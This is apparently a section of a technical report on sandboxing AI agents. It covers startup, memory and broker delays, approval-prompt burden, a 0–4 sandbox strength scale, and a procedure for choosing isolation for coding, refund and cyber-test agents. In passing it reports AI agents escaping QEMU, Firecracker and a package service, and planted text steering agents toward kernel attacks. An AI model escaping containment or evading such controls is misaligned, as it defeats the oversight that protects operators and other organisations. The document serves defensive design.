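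Missing software causes much longer delays. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container whose image was not yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become ready. Downloading and unpacking the layer that held three Python packages took 15.0 of those seconds. Restoring a snapshot with one of the packages already loaded took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. But operators cannot prepare for everything, since the agent imported new packages after its first step in 30.8% of 6,833 recorded sessions.

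Memory often limits how many agents a host can run. The server in *Computer Environments* could hold 512 light containers in 5% of its memory, but larger jobs need more memory. *TenonAgent* (2026) notes that a sandbox can occupy a lot of memory while its agent waits for the model. Measurements in *TideSand* (2026) show the same pattern, with short bursts of processor use and memory that stays full between them.

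This pattern also affects the price of a hosted sandbox. According to *Tide* (2026), hosted platforms give each agent its own microVM, which sits idle whenever the agent waits for the model. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) calculates the bill under AWS's pricing for Lambda microVMs. Suspending a machine soon after it goes idle reduces the charge for running time but adds charges for saving and restoring snapshots, while keeping it running means paying for idle time. A provider's hourly rate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a task. The billing company should run the same few repairs on each service and compare the bills.

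The Airlock results show how much time it adds to give the supervisor its own virtual machine (VM), but not how much memory protection adds, because both arrangements used confidential VMs on a board that only imitated the hardware feature. Across 12 tasks, the average time rose from 85.7 seconds with one VM to 91.4 with two, and to 95.0 with the outside ledger.

The 7% increase from the second VM is uncertain because the agents took different numbers of steps in different runs. Disk-heavy tasks even finished 4% faster under Airlock. Local processing time per step, a clearer measure, rose by 28%, but this had little effect on the total time because the model took about 65 seconds per task.

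Most of the ledger's delay came from waiting for new secure connections. Each wait averaged 259 milliseconds, and a task opened about 15 connections. A harness that kept its connection to the model open would presumably wait less often.

### The delay from checking requests

Most checks on individual requests take much less time than a model takes to reply. The table lists the delays that Commey, Kodathala, and Xu and colleagues measured on their own systems.

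| Check | Added time | Date |
|---|---|---|
| One request through Zero-Trust Agent Cells | 4.0 ms | October 2026 |
| One program started through Zero-Trust Agent Cells | 8.5–18.4 ms, including the request | October 2026 |
| All three CapLease steps for one approval | 0.92 ms on average | August 2026 |
| One aiAuthZ decision | At most 0.03 ms | July 2026 |

The last figure covers only the decision, so a gateway on another machine also adds a network trip.

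Suppose the billing agent makes 200 brokered requests during a repair, and 100 of them start a program such as a test.

- The 100 requests that start no program add 100 × 4.0 ms, or 0.40 seconds.
- The 100 that start a program add 100 × 8.5 to 18.4 ms, or 0.85 to 1.84 seconds.
- Together they add 1.25 to 2.24 seconds.

In the Airlock tests, the model took 6.2 to 6.5 seconds per step. If the agent makes one request per step, the model needs 21 to 22 minutes for all 200 requests, and the broker adds less than 0.2% to that time. *Caging the Agents* gives 0.5 to 3 seconds for a model's reply, and even at 0.5 seconds the broker would add about 2%. Checking all 200 requests with aiAuthZ would add 6 milliseconds in total, and a CapLease record for the refund would add about 1 millisecond.

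This calculation assumes that only one agent uses the broker. Commey's broker handles one request at a time and reached about 300 small file reads per second. If several agents shared it, one agent's long test run would delay all the others. Commey's design avoids this by running one broker for each session.

### Time spent by people

Approval prompts can add far more delay than the software does. Commey's system required approval 8 times in 46 operations. At that rate, 200 requests would produce about 35 prompts, and answering them at ten seconds each would take nearly six minutes, more than 150 times the broker's delay. Ordinary work may need fewer prompts, since Commey's operations deliberately included sensitive files and reviewed commits. But carefully reviewing a code change would take longer than ten seconds.

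Blocked work also takes up employees' time. Commey's system could not complete three of seven workflows, and aiAuthZ stopped a legitimate payment to a new payee. An employee then has to do the work by hand or change the rules, and a rushed change can create a security gap.

Some users avoid these drawbacks by not using a sandbox. In an informal survey for *SideKernel*, fewer than 40% of 68 coding-agent users ran their agents in a sandbox. Respondents complained about sharing files with the sandbox and about setting up their tools and logins again inside it. Many respondents came from personal contacts and a university course, so the percentage may not apply to other users. The complaints are still useful to anyone choosing a product, because a sandbox gives no protection when users turn it off.

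### A strength scale for sandboxes

Product descriptions often use the word "sandbox" without explaining what it restricts. To make products easier to compare, *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy* by georgebuilds scores each product's strength from 0 to 4 on seven layers: isolation of running code, resource limits, files, network access, credentials, control over actions, and logs.

| Score | Meaning | Example |
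|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing enforces a limit | An agent with all of its user's rights |
| 1 | The agent can ignore or avoid the limit | A proxy setting that programs may disregard |
| 2 | Separate software enforces the limit, and the operator can change it | A basic container |
| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can loosen it during the session | Landlock or Seatbelt rules |
| 4 | The hardware enforces the limit, or the protected thing is absent from the sandbox | A microVM, or a broker that keeps keys outside |

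The scoring guide, *Agent Sandbox Taxonomy (AST)*, also gives gVisor a 3 for isolation and confidential VMs a 4.

Separate scores can reveal a weakness that a single rating would hide. For example, E2B's hosted sandbox scores 4 for isolation because it uses Firecracker, but only 1 for credentials because the agent can read keys in its environment variables. georgebuilds says the most common setup combines a strong virtual machine with an open network and keys the agent can read, and that this gives a false sense of security.

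The scale classifies limits by how they work, not by how hard they are to break. gVisor and a Landlock sandbox both score 3, although gVisor exposes much less of the host's kernel. The definition of a 4 also overstates the protection that virtual machines provide. It treats the host's kernel as out of reach, but Dinaburg's agent escaped from QEMU, and PwnEscape demonstrated an escape from Firecracker.

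To score a combination of products, georgebuilds takes the highest score at each layer. The result can be too high if one product leaves a way around the other, as the harness's built-in tools did for aiAuthZ. The scoring guide does warn that escaping the sandbox defeats any control running inside it.

TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the head of the software company Coder, points out that the scale does not cover what happens after an escape, such as replacing stolen keys, or how quickly a warning reaches a person. It also notes that nearly all the published scores come from documentation instead of tests. No layer covers whether a used approval can be used again after someone restores a backup, which matters for the refund agent.

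### A selection procedure

Choosing a sandbox and choosing where to keep protected state are separate decisions. The possible harm mainly determines where the state should go, while the agent's abilities and the number of users determine how strong the sandbox should be.

1. **Consequence.** List the actions that nobody could undo, such as payments, sent messages and leaked secrets. Keep the keys, policy, approvals and logs for these actions on a machine that the agent's host cannot administer. If people can discard or repair everything the agent does, a broker under another account on the same machine may be enough.
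2. **Capability.** Consider what the agent could do if it, or someone directing it, tried to escape. A command sandbox or a container is a reasonable defence against mistakes. An agent that could exploit a kernel flaw needs a microVM with few devices, on a host that receives updates quickly. This now applies to any leading model that runs commands unattended, since AI agents built working attacks on hundreds of kernel flaws in 2026.
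3. **Number of users.** Count the people whose data is on the host. Agents that work for different customers need separate kernels and separate credentials. An escape could still expose every customer on the host, so the most sensitive work should have a host of its own.
4. **Other routes.** Turn off tools that bypass the broker, remove unnecessary mounts and block unneeded network destinations.
5. **Trial run.** Have the agent do ordinary work for a week, and count the prompts and refusals. Fix the rules that cause the most trouble before people start turning the protection off.

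The procedure gives different answers for a personal coding agent, the refund agent and an agent that someone is testing for its hacking skills.

| | Personal coding agent | Refund agent | Cyber-capable agent under test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst likely harm | Lost files, leaked keys | Repeated or misdirected payments | Attacks on other organisations |
| People affected | One developer | The company and its customers | Anyone the agent can reach |
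| Sandbox | Command sandbox, or a microVM for unfamiliar code | MicroVM | MicroVM on a computer used for nothing else |
| Protected state | Outside the workspace, with a key broker | A separate server | A separate network and separate accounts |
| Network | Listed sites | The broker and the model | None, or only what the test requires |
| Main cost | Setting up tools | Running a second server | Hardware, monitoring and rebuilding |

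#### A personal coding agent

In *Sandboxing and AI*, a survey of the field, security engineer Kingscote (2026) suggests that an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a developer's own machine. This seems right if the developer knows the code and is watching the agent. A command sandbox adds only milliseconds of delay and needs no virtual machine, and version control can undo most bad edits if the agent cannot damage the repository's history.

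A microVM with a private copy of the code is a better choice when the developer opens a stranger's repository or leaves the agent running overnight, because planted text could direct an unattended agent to attack the kernel. The microVM's start-up time hardly matters in a session that lasts for hours. In both cases the developer still needs a key broker and should review changed files before running them outside the sandbox.

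#### The refund agent

Each refund is small, but the company may not be able to recover it. The broker and the protected state should therefore be on a separate server with its own administrators, and the agent can run in a microVM.

The main cost is the second server, which someone has to update, back up and monitor. The company could save money by running the repair and the refund as separate jobs. The repair agent, which runs code and tests, would then have no access to the broker, and the refund agent would need no shell.

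A confidential VM for the broker would be worth using only if the company did not trust its cloud provider with the payment key.

#### A cyber-capable agent under test

An organisation that tests an agent's hacking skills should assume that the agent may escape from any virtual machine given enough time. The host should therefore contain nothing worth stealing and have no route to other systems. *Secure Agent Harness Execution*, guidance from the security company CrowdStrike, recommends a dedicated virtual machine for each harness and a network that blocks every destination not explicitly allowed. For riskier work, it also recommends separate cloud accounts with their own identities and logs.

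The testers can copy software packages onto the machine beforehand, so the agent doesn't need a package service like the one OpenAI's agents escaped through. They should use fake credentials wherever the test allows, and keep the grading data on a separate machine for the same reason the company keeps its refund ledger on one.

Kingscote argues that this kind of testing needs a whole system of controls, preferably nested layers with monitoring at each one. Approval prompts are little use because a long test can involve thousands of actions, too many for a person to review one at a time. The testers need automatic alerts and a shutdown control that works from outside the host. They should also rebuild the machine from a clean copy after each run.
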